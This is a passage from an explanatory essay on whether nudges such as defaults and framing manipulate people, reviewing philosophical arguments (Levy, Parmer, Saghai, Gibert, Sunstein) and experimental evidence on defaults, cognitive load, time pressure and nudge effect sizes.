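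Another explanation draws on Kant's principle that nobody should treat a person merely as a means. Claudia Mills writes that a manipulator is interested in reasons as "causal levers" and will use any reason that moves the person, good or bad. Renzo adds that manipulators use their victims' reasoning rather than switching it off. To make the sale, the shop needs its customer to use her good sense and conclude that, with only two left, she had better buy now.

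It is less clear that a well-meaning surgeon uses her patient in this way, because she is serving his ends rather than her own. Renzo answers that she has made his happiness her end without treating him as free to decide whether and how to pursue it. She still imposes an end on him, even though it is for his own good. This explains why a patient might resent a trick that saved his life. But the argument applies only where the helper has interfered with someone's reasoning. A clinic that texts a patient about her appointment also wants her to be healthy, but it does not use her as a means, because she can still decide as well as before.

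*Evaluating Manipulation* (2025) offers a welfarist argument that may appeal to people who find Kant unpersuasive. The argument is that manipulators replace the choices of people who probably know their own situation best with those of outsiders who probably lack important information. On this view, a well-informed manipulator would do less wrong, which a Kantian would deny.

Sophie Gibert argues that manipulation has no special wrong of its own, and that when it is wrong, it is wrong because it infringes some other right. If she is right, we can judge the four cases without agreeing on a definition of manipulation. The surgeon may infringe her patient's right to give informed consent, and the shop its customers' right not to be cheated, whereas nobody has an obvious right not to hear that his neighbours have paid their tax. But her account requires an independent right behind every wrongful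 case, and it is not obvious which right the ambitious employee infringes when he openly offers his colleague a drink.

Few philosophers think that manipulation is always wrong. An interrogator who manipulates a terrorist into revealing where a bomb is hidden seems justified. The common view is that manipulation is presumptively wrong, but that other considerations can outweigh or sometimes cancel this presumption. The presumption still affects how people should nudge. If the surgeon can give both the survival rate and the death rate by adding one sentence, she should, even if the operation is worth having.

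Wilkinson thinks the presumption disappears when the target agrees. People often know their own weaknesses and want help getting round them. He took eight years to join a pension scheme himself and would have welcomed automatic enrolment. But his exception does not cover nudges that nobody notices, or people who never agreed, such as employees in the automatic version of Save More Tomorrow.

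## The case that nudges respect reason or are justified anyway

Defenders of nudging have three answers to the charge of manipulation. Some deny that nudges bypass people's reasoning. Others say that an influence leaves people in control as long as they can easily resist it. Others admit that some nudges manipulate people, but deny that this makes those nudges wrong.

| Argument | Best objection |
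|---|---|
| Manipulation gets round people's reasoning. Defaults and frames give people reasons, such as an expert's recommendation. So defaults and frames need not manipulate. | A designer can make the cue work whether or not a sound recommendation lies behind it. |
| An influence leaves people free if they can easily resist it. People can easily resist most nudges. So most nudges leave them free. | Some nudges change what people want, so that they never try to resist. |
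| Manipulation is permissible if something outweighs the wrong, or if it infringes no right. Some manipulative nudges meet one of these conditions. So those nudges are permissible. | Good results do not excuse a manipulative method when a more honest one would do nearly as well. |

### Defaults and frames as recommendations

The philosopher Neil Levy argues in *Nudge, nudge, wink, wink* that most nudges give people reasons, which they respond to without necessarily noticing. He thinks critics and supporters of nudging both wrongly assume that nudges act on unintelligent processes underneath a person's reasoning.

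Levy's argument depends on what counts as reasoning. He defines a reason as a consideration for or against doing or believing something, and a reasoning mechanism as one whose function is to respond to such considerations according to their real weight. Such a mechanism can be fast and unconscious. If the mechanisms behind defaults and framing effects have this function, nudges that use them don't bypass reasoning any more than arguments do.

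Levy cites evidence that people treat defaults and frames as implicit recommendations. When an employer makes one pension plan the default, employees may reasonably infer that someone who understands pensions thought it suitable. A patient whose surgeon says that 90% of people survive an operation may likewise infer that the surgeon favours it. A diner can reasonably order the dish a waiter recommends, even if he would have ordered another had the waiter recommended that instead. If wording conveys advice, two descriptions of the same operation give the patient different information, and he may reasonably respond to them differently.

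Levy applies this to a study of lung specialists. Given a description of a patient, 54% ordered a CT scan. Others read that a scan had already been ordered but not yet carried out, and 71% left the order in place. The researchers called the difference a bias, reasoning that only the clinical facts should matter. Levy replies that another qualified doctor's decision is also evidence about what the patient needs. He makes a similar argument about people who are tired or distracted, who rely more on defaults. Somebody too tired to judge for herself is temporarily less expert, and so has more reason to take advice, even if doing so looks like laziness.

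Elections are a harder case for Levy. Australians have to vote and to number every candidate, and some number them from top to bottom. By one estimate, this "donkey vote" makes up 0.7% of the total, enough to decide some seats. Officials draw the order by lot, so coming first is no evidence of merit. Levy answers that the tendency to treat the first name as recommended still has the function of tracking reasons, but misfires here. Deliberation also goes wrong when someone supplies false information, but it still counts as reasoning.

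Parmer (2023), in *Nudges, Nudging, and Self-Guidance Under the Influence*, sympathises with Levy but thinks he needs a better account of how reasoning misfires. A tobacco advertisement can draw attention to the fact that some attractive people smoke, which is no reason to buy cigarettes. To say that the viewer's reasoning has misfired, Levy needs to know what the mechanism is and what it does when it works properly. Calling it fast, effortless and automatic describes only its symptoms.

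A more practical difficulty is that anyone who knows that people read defaults as advice can set a default for any purpose. Some defaults, like the 3% pension contribution, don't reflect any expert's advice. Levy accepts that bad defaults undermine autonomy, much as lies do, by giving people bad reasons. His argument therefore defeats the claim that nudges are inherently manipulative, but each nudge still has to be judged by Cialdini's question of whether the cue is true. The argument also does little to justify defaults that work through inertia, since an employee who never opened the pension letter has not taken anybody's advice.

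Levy also answers Bovens, who complained that a diner would not count a dish's position as a reason to eat it. The philosopher John Doris similarly holds that a cause defeats a person's agency if she would not accept it as a reason once she knew about it. Levy thinks people's opinions about their own reasons are too unreliable to serve as a test. That is plausible for the lung specialists, some of whom might deny that a colleague's order had swayed them even though it was a good thing to consider. It is less plausible for the diner, unless he has grounds for thinking the cafeteria puts its best food first.

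Even a sound recommendation is harder to question when the patient has to infer it from the surgeon's choice of statistic. If she says "I would have the operation", he can ask why, or whether she earns more by operating. A surgeon who defends her wording as advice would therefore do better to give the advice openly.

Levy's boldest conclusion is that refusing to nudge can itself be disrespectful. Badly arranged options already give people bad reasons, he argues, and leaving them in place when better arrangements are available is like withholding a good argument. In *Nudges to reason* (2017), Levy defends nudges that make people more receptive to evidence, and says his critic has shown only that they may threaten autonomy when used in certain ways and circumstances. This is a fair reply to someone who rejects all nudges, but a critic can accept it and still object to a particular default.

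### Good reasoning under a nudge

Parmer's own defence starts from the rules of thumb that people are disposed to use. He distinguishes the nudge, which makes it possible to use a rule, from what triggers the rule and from the resulting action. One such rule is to do nothing if you can't make an informed choice. A pension default lets an employee follow this rule, because doing nothing now has a result. But her own judgement that she doesn't know enough about pensions triggers the rule, and even then she may decide to read up on them instead.

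Parmer thinks that someone who reasons well has to use rules that suit the situation and be able to drop them when she sees a reason to. Believing experts is a good rule, for example, but a viewer who hears a Dr Smog say on television that smoking doesn't cause lung cancer should make an exception if she thinks a cigarette company pays him.

Parmer argues that rules of thumb can meet the first requirement even though they ignore a lot of information, because a rule is good for someone only if she can use it, and people rarely have the time or memory to weigh everything. Simple rules can also be surprisingly accurate. Counting an option's good and bad features without weighting them can predict its quality better than a statistical regression when there are many correlated features.

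He is stricter than Levy about ballots. A voter who picks the first name would probably deny that its position was a reason. Parmer thinks that even if the order did happen to match the candidates' quality, unknown to her, "choose the first name" would still be a poor rule for her to reason with. He contrasts it with satisficing, or taking the first option that is good enough, which requires her to judge what is good enough. He therefore gives designers three requirements:

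1. The nudge should prompt a rule that is good to use in that situation.
2. Using the rule should draw on the person's own view of what matters.
3. If she sees a better reason to do something else, that should be able to stop her from following the rule.

The third requirement needs evidence. Parmer knows of no study that directly tests whether seeing such a reason interrupts the response to a nudge, and says that negative results would considerably strengthen the critics' case.

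The most important part of Parmer's paper is his warning that a nudge can meet all three requirements and still be manipulative. For example, a grocer puts his most profitable snacks at the entrance and better snacks, at about the same price, by the tills. Many customers take the first snack that is good enough. They have used a sensible rule and their own tastes, and could have walked on if they had seen any reason to. Yet the grocer has relied on their normal reasoning to get them to buy a worse snack for his own benefit. Parmer thinks this kind of manipulation is worse than critics have realised, because it works best on people acting on desires that are truly their own.

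Some shoppers wouldn't mind what the grocer does, since they expect shops to display whatever earns the most and can look further if they care. New employees don't usually expect the same of a pension scheme. Suppose one employer picks a cheap, well-run fund as the default, and another picks an expensive fund whose manager pays him a commission. Staff at both companies may reason equally well that they know little about investment and should leave the choice to someone who knows more, but only the second employer has abused that reasoning. Parmer's defence addresses Hausman and Welch's worry that people lose control of their deliberation, but it doesn't show that the person who designed the nudge acted properly.

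### Influence that people can easily resist

Other defenders focus less on whether an influence gives reasons and more on how much control it exerts. In *Salvaging the concept of nudge*, the bioethicist Saghai (2013) agrees with critics that leaving every option open isn't enough to preserve freedom of choice. He proposes that the person must keep every option she had before, and must also be able to easily avoid doing what the influencer wants if she doesn't want to do it. He calls the second condition substantial noncontrol.

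Whether someone can easily resist depends, for Saghai, on three things:

1. She can become aware of the pressure on her.
2. She can stop herself from going along with it.
3. Nothing in the influence or her circumstances seriously undermines either ability.

Time pressure, stress, tiredness, distraction and deference to authority can undermine them. When a policy affects a whole population, Saghai applies the test to the average person, though he holds officials responsible for foreseeable effects on more vulnerable people.

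Saghai calls an influence that leaves every option open but is hard to resist a behavioural prod. In one study, an investigator suggested to participants that they had loved asparagus the first time they tried it as children. Participants given this false memory liked asparagus more and would pay more for it. The change may have been good for their health, but they couldn't easily resist a belief they had no reason to doubt. Saghai also counts as a prod a television advertisement that shows butterflies and happy people while a monotonous voice lists a drug's side effects. He accepts a campaign in Montana that truthfully told students that 81% of them had four or fewer alcoholic drinks a week, though it would have been a prod if the figures had been inflated.

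Saghai thinks some decisions, such as certain ones about reproduction or the end of life, matter so much to running one's own life that even an easily resisted nudge may interfere too much. For trivial daily choices, he would allow a public health authority to use a prod, which involves more control than a nudge.

Saghai's first requirement seems to rule out nudges that people don't notice. He thinks it usually doesn't, because the mind monitors for conflicts between what people are doing and what they want, and makes them aware of any it detects. But this monitoring works best for people with strong, settled goals.

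De Marco and Douglas (2023) argue in *Nudge Transparency Is Not Required for Nudge Resistibility* that people can resist a nudge without being able to notice it. They imagine a chief executive, Giovanni, who has the company cafeteria put expensive, unhealthy snacks at eye level. Jacob has avoided such food for years because he wants an athletic body, so he finds and buys something healthier. His colleague Liliana is dieting and feels tempted, but she reminds herself of her plan and moves on. Neither suspects that the snacks' position has any effect, or that anyone chose it on purpose.

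One could object that Liliana has resisted a temptation and not a nudge, because resisting a nudge means intending to defy it. De Marco and Douglas reply that resistance in this sense has little moral importance. Suppose a cafeteria puts fruit at eye level, and a diner who hasn't noticed the tactic easily walks past the fruit and buys her usual cake. She couldn't have intended to defy the tactic, but it is hard to believe that the cafeteria has seriously wronged her for that reason. Their reply seems right, and it means that a hidden nudge can still be easy to resist.

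Jacob and Liliana know what they want to eat, but many new employees have no view about pensions, and Saghai admits that his test does not apply to people like them. Someone with no preference can't want to do otherwise, so it makes no sense to ask whether she could easily have done so. Saghai declines to call an influence on such people a nudge, and places it somewhere between controlling and noncontrolling. Employers rely on such people when they set a default. The influence may still be permissible, but its defenders can't appeal to resistibility.

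The surgeon's patient poses a deeper problem. He could refuse the operation if he wanted to, but the surgeon's wording may be the reason he doesn't want to. An influence that works by changing people's wishes will often pass a test of what they could do if their wishes were different. Saghai excludes lies because, he argues, they weaken people's ability to reject a belief, especially when they expect the speaker to be truthful. But "90% survive" is true. Saghai could exclude it as misleading, but then he would be objecting to what the surgeon conveyed, and the objection would no longer depend on the patient's ability to refuse.

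Take-up figures don't show how easily people can resist a nudge, either. If 90 of 100 employees keep a default, all 90 may be content with it. Schmidt and Engelen note that most nudges change the behavior of only a small share of people, but those few could be the ones least able to resist.

### Manipulation with a justification

In *Judging Nudging*, Nys and Engelen defend nudges that promote people's own health. They argue that nudges are not necessarily manipulative, that manipulative ones can be justified when they preserve people's autonomy, and that even nudges that violate some people's autonomy can be the legitimate result of a genuinely democratic procedure.

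They argue that removing a nudge wouldn't make people more autonomous. When a cafeteria moves the apples back to the bottom shelf, its customers don't start choosing for better reasons. They still respond to position, perhaps by taking the crisps that are now at eye level, and a customer who wants to eat well is then less likely to do so. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that removing nudges would restore people's autonomy. It is less effective against the complaint that somebody has deliberately used the customer's inattention, since nobody does that when the shelf's layout is unplanned.

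Democratic approval helps with a different worry, that officials have no authority to steer people. Voters can examine a policy and vote out the government that adopted it. But a majority can't consent for the people it outvotes. A driver who opposed the seat belt law knows that it applies to her and can keep arguing against it, while someone who voted against nudging won't know when to object if she never notices the nudge.

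Sunstein defends nudges by appealing to welfare, autonomy and dignity. If a cheap nudge would help people live longer or retire in comfort, he thinks an official who refuses to use it should have to justify that refusal. He also argues that good defaults support autonomy, because people have limited time and attention. A person who had to choose every setting on her phone and every fund in her pension would have little of either left for the things she cares about. Waldron called nudging an affront to dignity, but Sunstein thinks that most nudges, such as a reminder or a GPS route, insult nobody. He accepts that a manipulative intervention can violate both autonomy and dignity, especially when people have not consented to it.

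The argument about attention is the best of these, because it shares the critics' concern that people should run their own lives. An employee who spends the evening with her children instead of comparing funds is running her own life, and a good default means she loses less by doing so. The argument supports giving her a default she can trust, but it doesn't justify the employer in exploiting her inattention, because an openly explained default would free just as much of her evening. It also works better for decisions she would be glad to hand over, such as the choice of a fund, than for ones she would want to make herself, such as whether to have an operation.

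Another defence draws on Sarah Buss's point about courtship. If manipulation plays a harmless and even welcome part in how people fall in love, then showing that a nudge manipulates does not show that it is wrong. But the comparison makes most nudges look better than they are, because both people in a courtship can use such tactics and either can leave. Employees, for example, can't rearrange their employer's options in return. The nudges most like courtship are those between equals, as when a wife hides her husband's cigarettes and he hides her biscuits.

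### A wrong outweighed, or no wrong at all

In *The Wrong of Wrongful Manipulation*, Gibert (2023) argues that manipulation is wrong when it infringes a right against interference. On this account, manipulation that infringes no such right involves no wrong for its benefits to outweigh. This goes further than the view that benefits can justify manipulation.

Parmer (2024), in *Manipulation in Work and Play*, describes some of the cases Gibert relies on. A saleswoman shows a customer the suits first so that the sweaters and ties will seem cheap by comparison. A lawyer picks an expert witness who is charming and a family man. A basketball player taunts her opponent for playing it safe, hoping to provoke a reckless shot. A negotiator gets a hostage-taker to surrender by playing on his fragile masculinity. Each of them makes somebody reason worse, but Gibert finds nothing wrong in any of these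 cases. She adds that nobody owes the hostage-taker an apology afterwards, which suggests to her that the negotiator had no duty to avoid manipulating him, rather than a duty that the emergency overrode.

Parmer replies that the police don't owe the hostage-taker an apology for locking him up either, yet locking people up is normally wrong and needs a special justification. He also points out that the ethics of courtroom and sales tactics are disputed. Where such tactics are acceptable, he thinks competitive conventions can explain why. A boxer may punch his opponent, but this doesn't show that punching people is normally fine. The reply is convincing about basketball but less so about the saleswoman, because her customer came in to buy clothes and may not know he is in a contest.

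Gibert's account also has trouble with a case of her own. Molly and her friend Sue both like Tom, who isn't tall. Molly tells him, truthfully, that Sue has only dated tall men, hoping he will wrongly conclude that Sue isn't interested. Gibert says Molly infringes Tom's right not to be misled. Parmer asks why people should have a right against misleading remarks but none against manipulation. Parmer also objects that, without a general theory of these rights, Gibert can introduce a new right whenever a case requires one.

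The dispute makes a practical difference when a less manipulative method is available. Suppose an employer enrols new staff in a pension unless they decline. She can put the form among a dozen others on their first morning, knowing that tired newcomers leave boxes unchanged. Or she can send it in their second week with half a page of explanation. Both forms are accurate, and staff can opt out on either by ticking a box. Imagine 92 of every 100 stay enrolled with the first-morning form, and 90 with the second-week form.

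The first-morning form is probably a prod by Saghai's test, since she has chosen a moment when people are tired and distracted. If that is a wrong that good results can outweigh, two extra savers in every hundred can hardly justify it, because they would have declined given time to think. She should then send the form in the second week. But if it is not wrong at all, she needs no justification and may choose the first morning to gain those two savers or merely to save postage.

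The figures could also favour enrolling staff on the first morning. Suppose the second-week form put off so many staff that only 40 in every 100 stayed in, and most of the others later regretted leaving. The employer might then reasonably decide that their retirement mattered more than how she got them to save for it. The manipulation would still be a wrong, even if outweighed, so she should explain the scheme once people have settled in, remind them that they can leave, and change her method if she finds a better one. If the staff had themselves asked for first-morning enrolment, she would owe them none of this on account of the manipulation, because by Wilkinson's exception their agreement would have removed the wrong instead of outweighing it.

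Gibert could reach the same advice by saying that employees have a right to a fair chance to consider a decision about their own pay. That right is attractive, but it looks very much like a right against this kind of manipulation.

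## Do these techniques depend on fast thinking?

Many people on both sides of the argument about nudges assume that distracted people are easier to steer, for example when an employer hands out the pension form on a tiring first morning. If a technique works by triggering a shortcut in fast thinking, it should lose force when people stop to think and work at least as well when they are distracted, since distraction leaves them less able to look beyond the cue. Experimenters can test both predictions.

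In Chaiken's and Petty's experiments, likable and prestigious speakers mainly persuaded students whom the issue did not affect. This supports the first prediction for such speakers, but the results for requests and defaults are less clear.

### The photocopier experiment

Cialdini uses a photocopier experiment to argue that people can respond to a request almost as automatically as a turkey hen responds to her chicks. In *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action*, Langer, Blank and Chanowitz (1978) asked 120 people at a university library in New York to let them use the machine first, just as each person was about to pay for their copies. They gave some people no reason, told others "because I'm in a rush", and told others "because I have to make copies", which explains nothing. They counted the favour as small if the experimenter had fewer pages to copy than the other person, and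 large if the experimenter had more.

| Reason given | Agreed to a small favour | Agreed to a large favour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% of 15 people | 24% of 25 |
| "I have to make copies" | 93% of 15 | 24% of 25 |
| "I'm in a rush" | 94% of 16 | 42% of 24 |

When the favour was large and agreeing meant a longer wait, an empty reason did not increase agreement. A real reason seemed to help, although that difference fell just short of statistical significance. Langer and colleagues had predicted this, because they thought people would follow a familiar script until a request became demanding, and would then start to listen. Their claim is much narrower than the popular conclusion, drawn from the small favours, that any reason will do as long as it follows the word "because". The behaviour it describes is also fairly sensible, since there is little point in examining a stranger's reasons to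 avoid a delay of a minute or so.

Even the narrow claim rests on very few people, since 60% was nine people out of 15 and 93% was 14 out of 15. With both sizes of favour combined, 15 of 40 people agreed when given no reason, 20 of 40 when given the empty reason and 25 of 40 when given the real one, which suggests that the content of the reason mattered. Some people may also have taken the empty reason as a clumsy way of saying that the copies were urgent.

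Langer and colleagues also posted a pointless questionnaire to 40 Manhattan doctors and 40 people from the telephone directory. They expected doctors, who deal with a lot of correspondence, to return it more often if the covering letter had a familiar form, such as a signed request. The doctors did (55% against 32%), but the people from the directory returned it less often when the form was familiar (20% against 37%). The researchers suggested afterwards that this second group was probably used to a different kind of letter. That may be true, but the result gives their theory little support, because they could have explained either result after the fact.

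If people respond only to the form of a reason, a bad reason should work as well as a good one. In *Mindlessness or mindfulness* (1984), Folkes tested this idea in four studies. In the first, with 82 people at copying machines, fewer agreed when the experimenter said "because I don't want to wait" than when the experimenter claimed to feel really sick. Two more studies, with 42 and 96 people, failed to reproduce Langer's results. In the fourth, Folkes gave 69 students instructions meant to make them think about the requests, and their answers were consistent with the view that people pay attention to the content of a reason.

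These were only partial replications, because Folkes changed some of the reasons, and the samples were again small. But the results count against Langer's account, in which people pay attention only when a request has an unusual form or the favour is large. "Because I don't want to wait" has an ordinary form, so for a small favour it should have worked as well as any other reason.

### Defaults under distraction and deliberation

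Researchers have classed defaults as working through fast thinking more consistently than they have any other nudge. Van Gestel and colleagues tested this in two preregistered experiments, reported in *Do nudges make use of automatic processing?* (2020). Participants imagined renting a new flat and chose from 14 green extras, such as a smart thermostat, at £2 to £8 a month each. Half saw a list with nothing ticked, while the rest saw one with everything ticked and could remove unwanted extras to lower their rent.

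In the first experiment, 840 people chose extras while trying to remember a pattern of dots, which occupies the working memory that slow thinking needs. Some had an easy pattern of four dots in a line, and others had a much harder one of five scattered dots. On average, people ended up with 11.75 extras if everything was ticked at the start and 5.60 if nothing was. The harder pattern did not detectably change that gap. Among people who started with everything ticked, van Gestel and colleagues could also rule out any effect of the harder pattern larger than about one extra, but they did not run the same test on the gap itself.

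In the second experiment, half of 372 people read an instruction to think carefully, take as long as they needed and be ready to give at least three reasons. The researchers expected this to weaken the default, but the gap between the two lists stayed large (11.06 extras against 5.45 overall). The instruction led people to choose about one fewer extra, whichever list they had started with. One supplementary analysis suggested that deliberation might have altered the gap, but the evidence was too weak to count as a finding.

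This default worked when people were distracted, as the shortcut account predicted, but contrary to that account, it also worked when they deliberated. This result is awkward both for critics who think people would escape a nudge if they stopped to think and for defenders who rely on people's ability to do so.

The experiments don't settle the question. People with an easy pattern to remember had the capacity to think hard, but they may not have used it. If everybody was relying on fast thinking anyway, the harder pattern had no slow thinking to disrupt. Instructing people to deliberate avoids this problem, but someone can think at length about whether she wants a smart thermostat without asking why its box was already ticked. The flat was also imaginary, so a wrong choice cost nobody any money.

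De Ridder and colleagues found a similar pattern in their review of other nudges, which put snacks nearer or further away, placed an option in the middle of a display, or made people pick up sweets with sugar tongs. These nudges worked about as well on people who were distracted or had depleted self-control as on anyone else. In one study, hungry people made less healthy food choices than people who had eaten, but the difference disappeared when both groups read that most people preferred the healthy option, so the message had a larger effect on the hungry group.

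There is less evidence from real choices. Franken, Briers and colleagues (2025), in *Default nudges in snacking*, ran two field experiments and again found that people's mental capacity made no difference to the effect of a default. They also found that unhealthy defaults influenced which snacks people chose, while healthy ones seemed to fail. This counts against any simple account in which people accept whatever is preselected.

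### Two seconds to decide

The main evidence on the other side is in *The Limits of Defaults*, where White, Jiang and Albarracín (2021) argue that defaults work mostly on people in a hurry. In their first experiment, 122 people decided whether to give a ten-cent bonus to a children's cancer charity. Overall the default made almost no difference, but it raised donations among people who decided in under 1.6 seconds and lowered them among people who took more than 3.9 seconds.

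There is a dull explanation for that pattern. People who accepted the default could simply move on, while people who rejected it had to click on a smiley face, which takes time. The slower group would therefore contain more people who had switched, whatever they had been thinking. White and colleagues knew that people's natural speed could mislead them, so in later experiments they set the time themselves. Participants now only imagined giving the ten cents away, and had either two seconds or as long as they liked:

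| Experiment | Time allowed | Donated when giving was the default | Donated when keeping the money was the default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second (119 people) | Two seconds | 73% | 31% |
| Second | Unlimited | 50% | 57% |
| Third (222 people) | Two seconds | 86% | 32% |
| Third | Unlimited | 74% | 57% |

A fourth experiment, with 637 Americans, found that the time limit strengthened the default even when people did not know there was one.

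These results may reflect how quickly people could select an answer more than how they thought. Before the clock started, participants had read about the charity and the default and explained the arrangement in their own words. The time limit then roughly halved the share who switched, under both defaults and in both experiments. In the third experiment, the average answer under time pressure came at two seconds, which was the limit. Many people may have known what they wanted but run out of time to select it. The fourth experiment fits this explanation, since people who do not know about a deadline have no reason to fall back on a shortcut but can still run out of time.

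The claim that defaults do little when people have time is also too strong. With about 30 people in each group, the second experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect, and the third found a gap of 17 percentage points that fell just short of statistical significance. Defaults had a very large effect on Van Gestel's participants, who had no deadline. The type of decision may partly explain the difference. Most people can quickly say whether they want to give ten cents to sick children, but few have a settled view on 14 household fittings.

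White told the Illinois News Bureau that a default which catches people off guard may lead them to select something by accident, so whoever sets it should weigh its benefits against those errors. This advice does not depend on the psychology, and it also applies to the employer with the first-morning form.

### Doubts about two kinds of thinking

Van Gestel's and White's results conflict less if fast thinking is not a single thing. Van Gestel and colleagues limited people's available working memory, while White and colleagues limited their time. Older versions of the theory treated being fast and not needing working memory as two marks of the same system. David Melnikoff and John Bargh argue in "The mythical number two" (2018) that such features do not reliably occur together. An experienced driver, for example, brakes quickly and with little effort, but also on purpose. If Melnikoff and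 Bargh are right, a technique might depend on haste without depending on distraction, and asking whether it "uses System 1" combines several separate questions.

Evans and Stanovich can reply that they define slow thinking by its use of working memory, not its speed. Van Gestel and colleagues adopt this definition and think most theorists would accept at least that much. On this view, the dot patterns tested the defining feature of slow thinking, while the two-second limit tested only a feature that tends to go with it. The reply preserves the distinction between fast and slow thinking but makes it less useful in the debate about nudges. If fast thinking need not be biased or unconscious, showing that a nudge relies on it does not show that the nudge exploits a mistake.

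Research on reasoning also suggests that these techniques may not depend on fast thinking. Bence Bago and Wim De Neys found that people who solve a logical problem correctly have often got the right answer at once, before deliberating. Gerd Gigerenzer argues that shortcuts are rules adapted to the situations in which people use them, and that they can match or beat methods that use more information. If so, we have no reason to expect deliberation to remove a shortcut's influence. Someone who usually follows expert advice may still decide to follow it after thinking it over.

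Kahneman also considers quick responses generally good, so he and Gigerenzer differ partly in emphasis. But a rule that works in one situation can fail in another, and a choice architect can create the situation. Erfanian, Meunier and Gajewski (2026), in *The Effect of Cognitive Load and Default Nudges on Decision‐Making*, gave people an auditing task while they remembered dot patterns. Under this mental load, a default made their judgements faster and more accurate when the preselected answer was the most probable one, and less accurate when it was not.

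### Why people keep a default

Experiments on cognitive load and time pressure help show when defaults work, but the charge of manipulation depends more on why they work. In *Partitioning Default Effects*, Dinner, Johnson and colleagues (2010) distinguish three ways a default can work: it can save effort, imply a recommendation, or shift the reference point, so that people judge the alternative by what they would give up. They expect each to matter in some situations.

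The case for saved effort is strongest outside the laboratory. Chileans who did not want to be organ donors could once tick a box when they renewed their identity cards, but later needed a notarised statement, which very likely discouraged some of them. Luo, Li and colleagues (2023), in *A meta-analytic cognitive framework of nudge and sludge*, combined 184 field trials and found that changing the effort a choice requires had more effect than trying to change people's motivation. But they count every default as a change in effort, so their result cannot show that defaults work by saving effort, and they warn of possible publication bias.

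Van Gestel and colleagues doubt that effort explains their result. Adding an extra was as easy as removing one, yet people who started with nothing ticked made 5.60 changes on average, while those who started with everything ticked made 2.25. But people who wanted about ten of the 14 extras would have had about ten to add and only about four to remove, so effort may still have played a part.

The main evidence for implied recommendation is a set of experiments that Craig McKenzie and colleagues published in 2006. They found that people who set a default tend to reveal their own preference, and that people who face one tend to read it as advice. *When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) also cites a study in which defaults worked less well on people who distrusted whoever had set them, a difference that inertia alone would not produce.

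Jachimowicz and colleagues compared all three routes across 58 datasets. Two trained coders read each study's design and rated how much it probably involved each route. Defaults had larger effects where the coders saw an implied recommendation or a shifted reference point, but ease made no difference. However, the coders were guessing at what participants were thinking, and Jachimowicz and colleagues point out that experiments rarely vary how hard it is to opt out. A study of people who had to opt out through a notary, as in Chile, might have shown an effect of ease.

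Dinner and colleagues tested the reference point directly. Participants imagined that a builder had fitted 18 light bulbs in their home, either ordinary ones costing $9 or energy-saving ones costing $54, and offered to swap them without charging for labour. In one experiment, 43.8% chose the ordinary bulbs when those were already fitted, compared with 20.2% when the energy-saving ones were. Participants wrote down their thoughts before choosing, and they tended to think of more points in favour of the bulbs already fitted and to think of them earlier.

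Dinner and colleagues explain this through memory. People consider one side of a question and then the other, and the reasons they recall first make it harder to recall the rest. A default determines which side they consider first. To test this, the researchers told 126 people which side to start with. When people started with the case for the bulbs already fitted, the default shifted choices by 39 percentage points. The shift was only seven points, and not statistically significant, when they started with the case for the alternative.

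These were small groups making an imaginary choice. Dinner and colleagues found mixed evidence that effort affected the choice and no sign that implied recommendation did. But they measured implied recommendation by asking people whether they had chosen what the builder seemed to want, which people may not know or may not want to admit. The experiment on the order of thoughts is more convincing because it does not rely on people's explanations of their own choices.

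This explanation also suggests why telling people to think carefully did so little in van Gestel's second experiment. Someone who starts from the ticked boxes and thinks harder may just find more reasons to keep them. A few other findings also suggest that where people start matters more than how long they think. De Ridder and colleagues report that giving people more time does not weaken a default, but asking them to say what they want before they choose may weaken it, and asking them to list the good points of the other option can remove the effect.

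### How the route affects the charge of manipulation

Suppose three employees stay in the same pension scheme. Ann keeps meaning to look at the form and never does. Ben assumes that his employer has taken advice and chosen a decent scheme. Carla reads everything, spends an evening weighing it up, and finds that reasons for staying come to mind more easily than reasons for leaving.

Ann has made no decision that her employer could have corrupted, so her case depends mainly on how hard it is to opt out. She has little to complain about if she only has to tick a box. But if she needs a notary, the employer is relying on an obstacle to keep her in, and can hardly claim that she could easily choose otherwise.

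Levy's defence of nudges fits Ben's case well, provided the advice he inferred is real. Dinner and colleagues recommend that policymakers who expect people to read a default as advice either endorse it openly or say that it is not a recommendation. Either step would protect Ben from relying on advice that nobody meant to give.

Carla's case is the most troubling, although she has thought the hardest. The default has influenced how she evaluates the options, which is what worries Hausman and Welch. She would sincerely say that she had considered both sides. Telling her that her employer isn't recommending the scheme would not help, because she never thought he was. He has to set some default, but he could also ask staff what they want from their pay before they choose, or ask them to write down the case for each option. If he has thought of this and decides against it because fewer people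 would stay in the scheme, he is relying on Carla's one-sided reasoning, and he can't defend himself by saying that she reasoned slowly.

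## How large are the effects of nudges?

An employer choosing a default for Ann, Ben and Carla also needs to know how many people like them it will influence and how much they could gain. Early experiments suggested that a small change to a form or a food counter could greatly change behaviour. Since 2020, researchers have sharply lowered those estimates, in some analyses to almost zero, and they still disagree about how much lower the estimates should be.

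### Effect sizes and publication bias

When an outcome is yes or no, researchers usually report the effect in percentage points. If 20 of every 100 employees join a pension without a reminder and 25 join with one, the reminder has an effect of five percentage points, which is a 25% increase on the original rate.

For amounts, such as savings or calories, researchers often use a standardised effect size called Cohen's *d*. This is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individuals vary. Suppose employees save 5% of their pay on average, with a standard deviation of four percentage points, and a nudge raises the average to 6%. Then *d* is (6 − 5) ÷ 4, or 0.25. Dividing by the standard deviation puts dollars, calories and kilowatt-hours on one scale, but it also means that *d* can be large merely because people in a study differed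 little from one another.

Publication bias can inflate either measure. Suppose a reminder really raises enrolment by two points, and ten teams each test it on a few hundred people. Their results vary by chance: −4, −2, −1, 0, 1, 2, 3, 5, 7 and 9. The average is 2, but if journals publish only the three highest results, the published average is 7. With much larger samples, all ten results would be close to two points, and losing some of them would matter little. A meta-analysis, which pools the results of many studies, has to estimate the missing results because collecting more published papers does not correct the bias.

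### The dispute over *d* = 0.43

Mertens and colleagues (2022), in *The effectiveness of nudging*, pooled 447 effects from 212 publications and found an average *d* of 0.43. The philosopher Leonard Dung (2025), in *The Effectiveness of Nudging and Its Ethical Implications*, quotes a comparison in which a treatment with the same effect on intelligence would add about six and a half IQ points. Mertens and colleagues also found signs of moderate publication bias. Correcting for moderate bias reduced the average to 0.31, and correcting for severe bias reduced it to 0.08, but they kept 0.43 as their main result.

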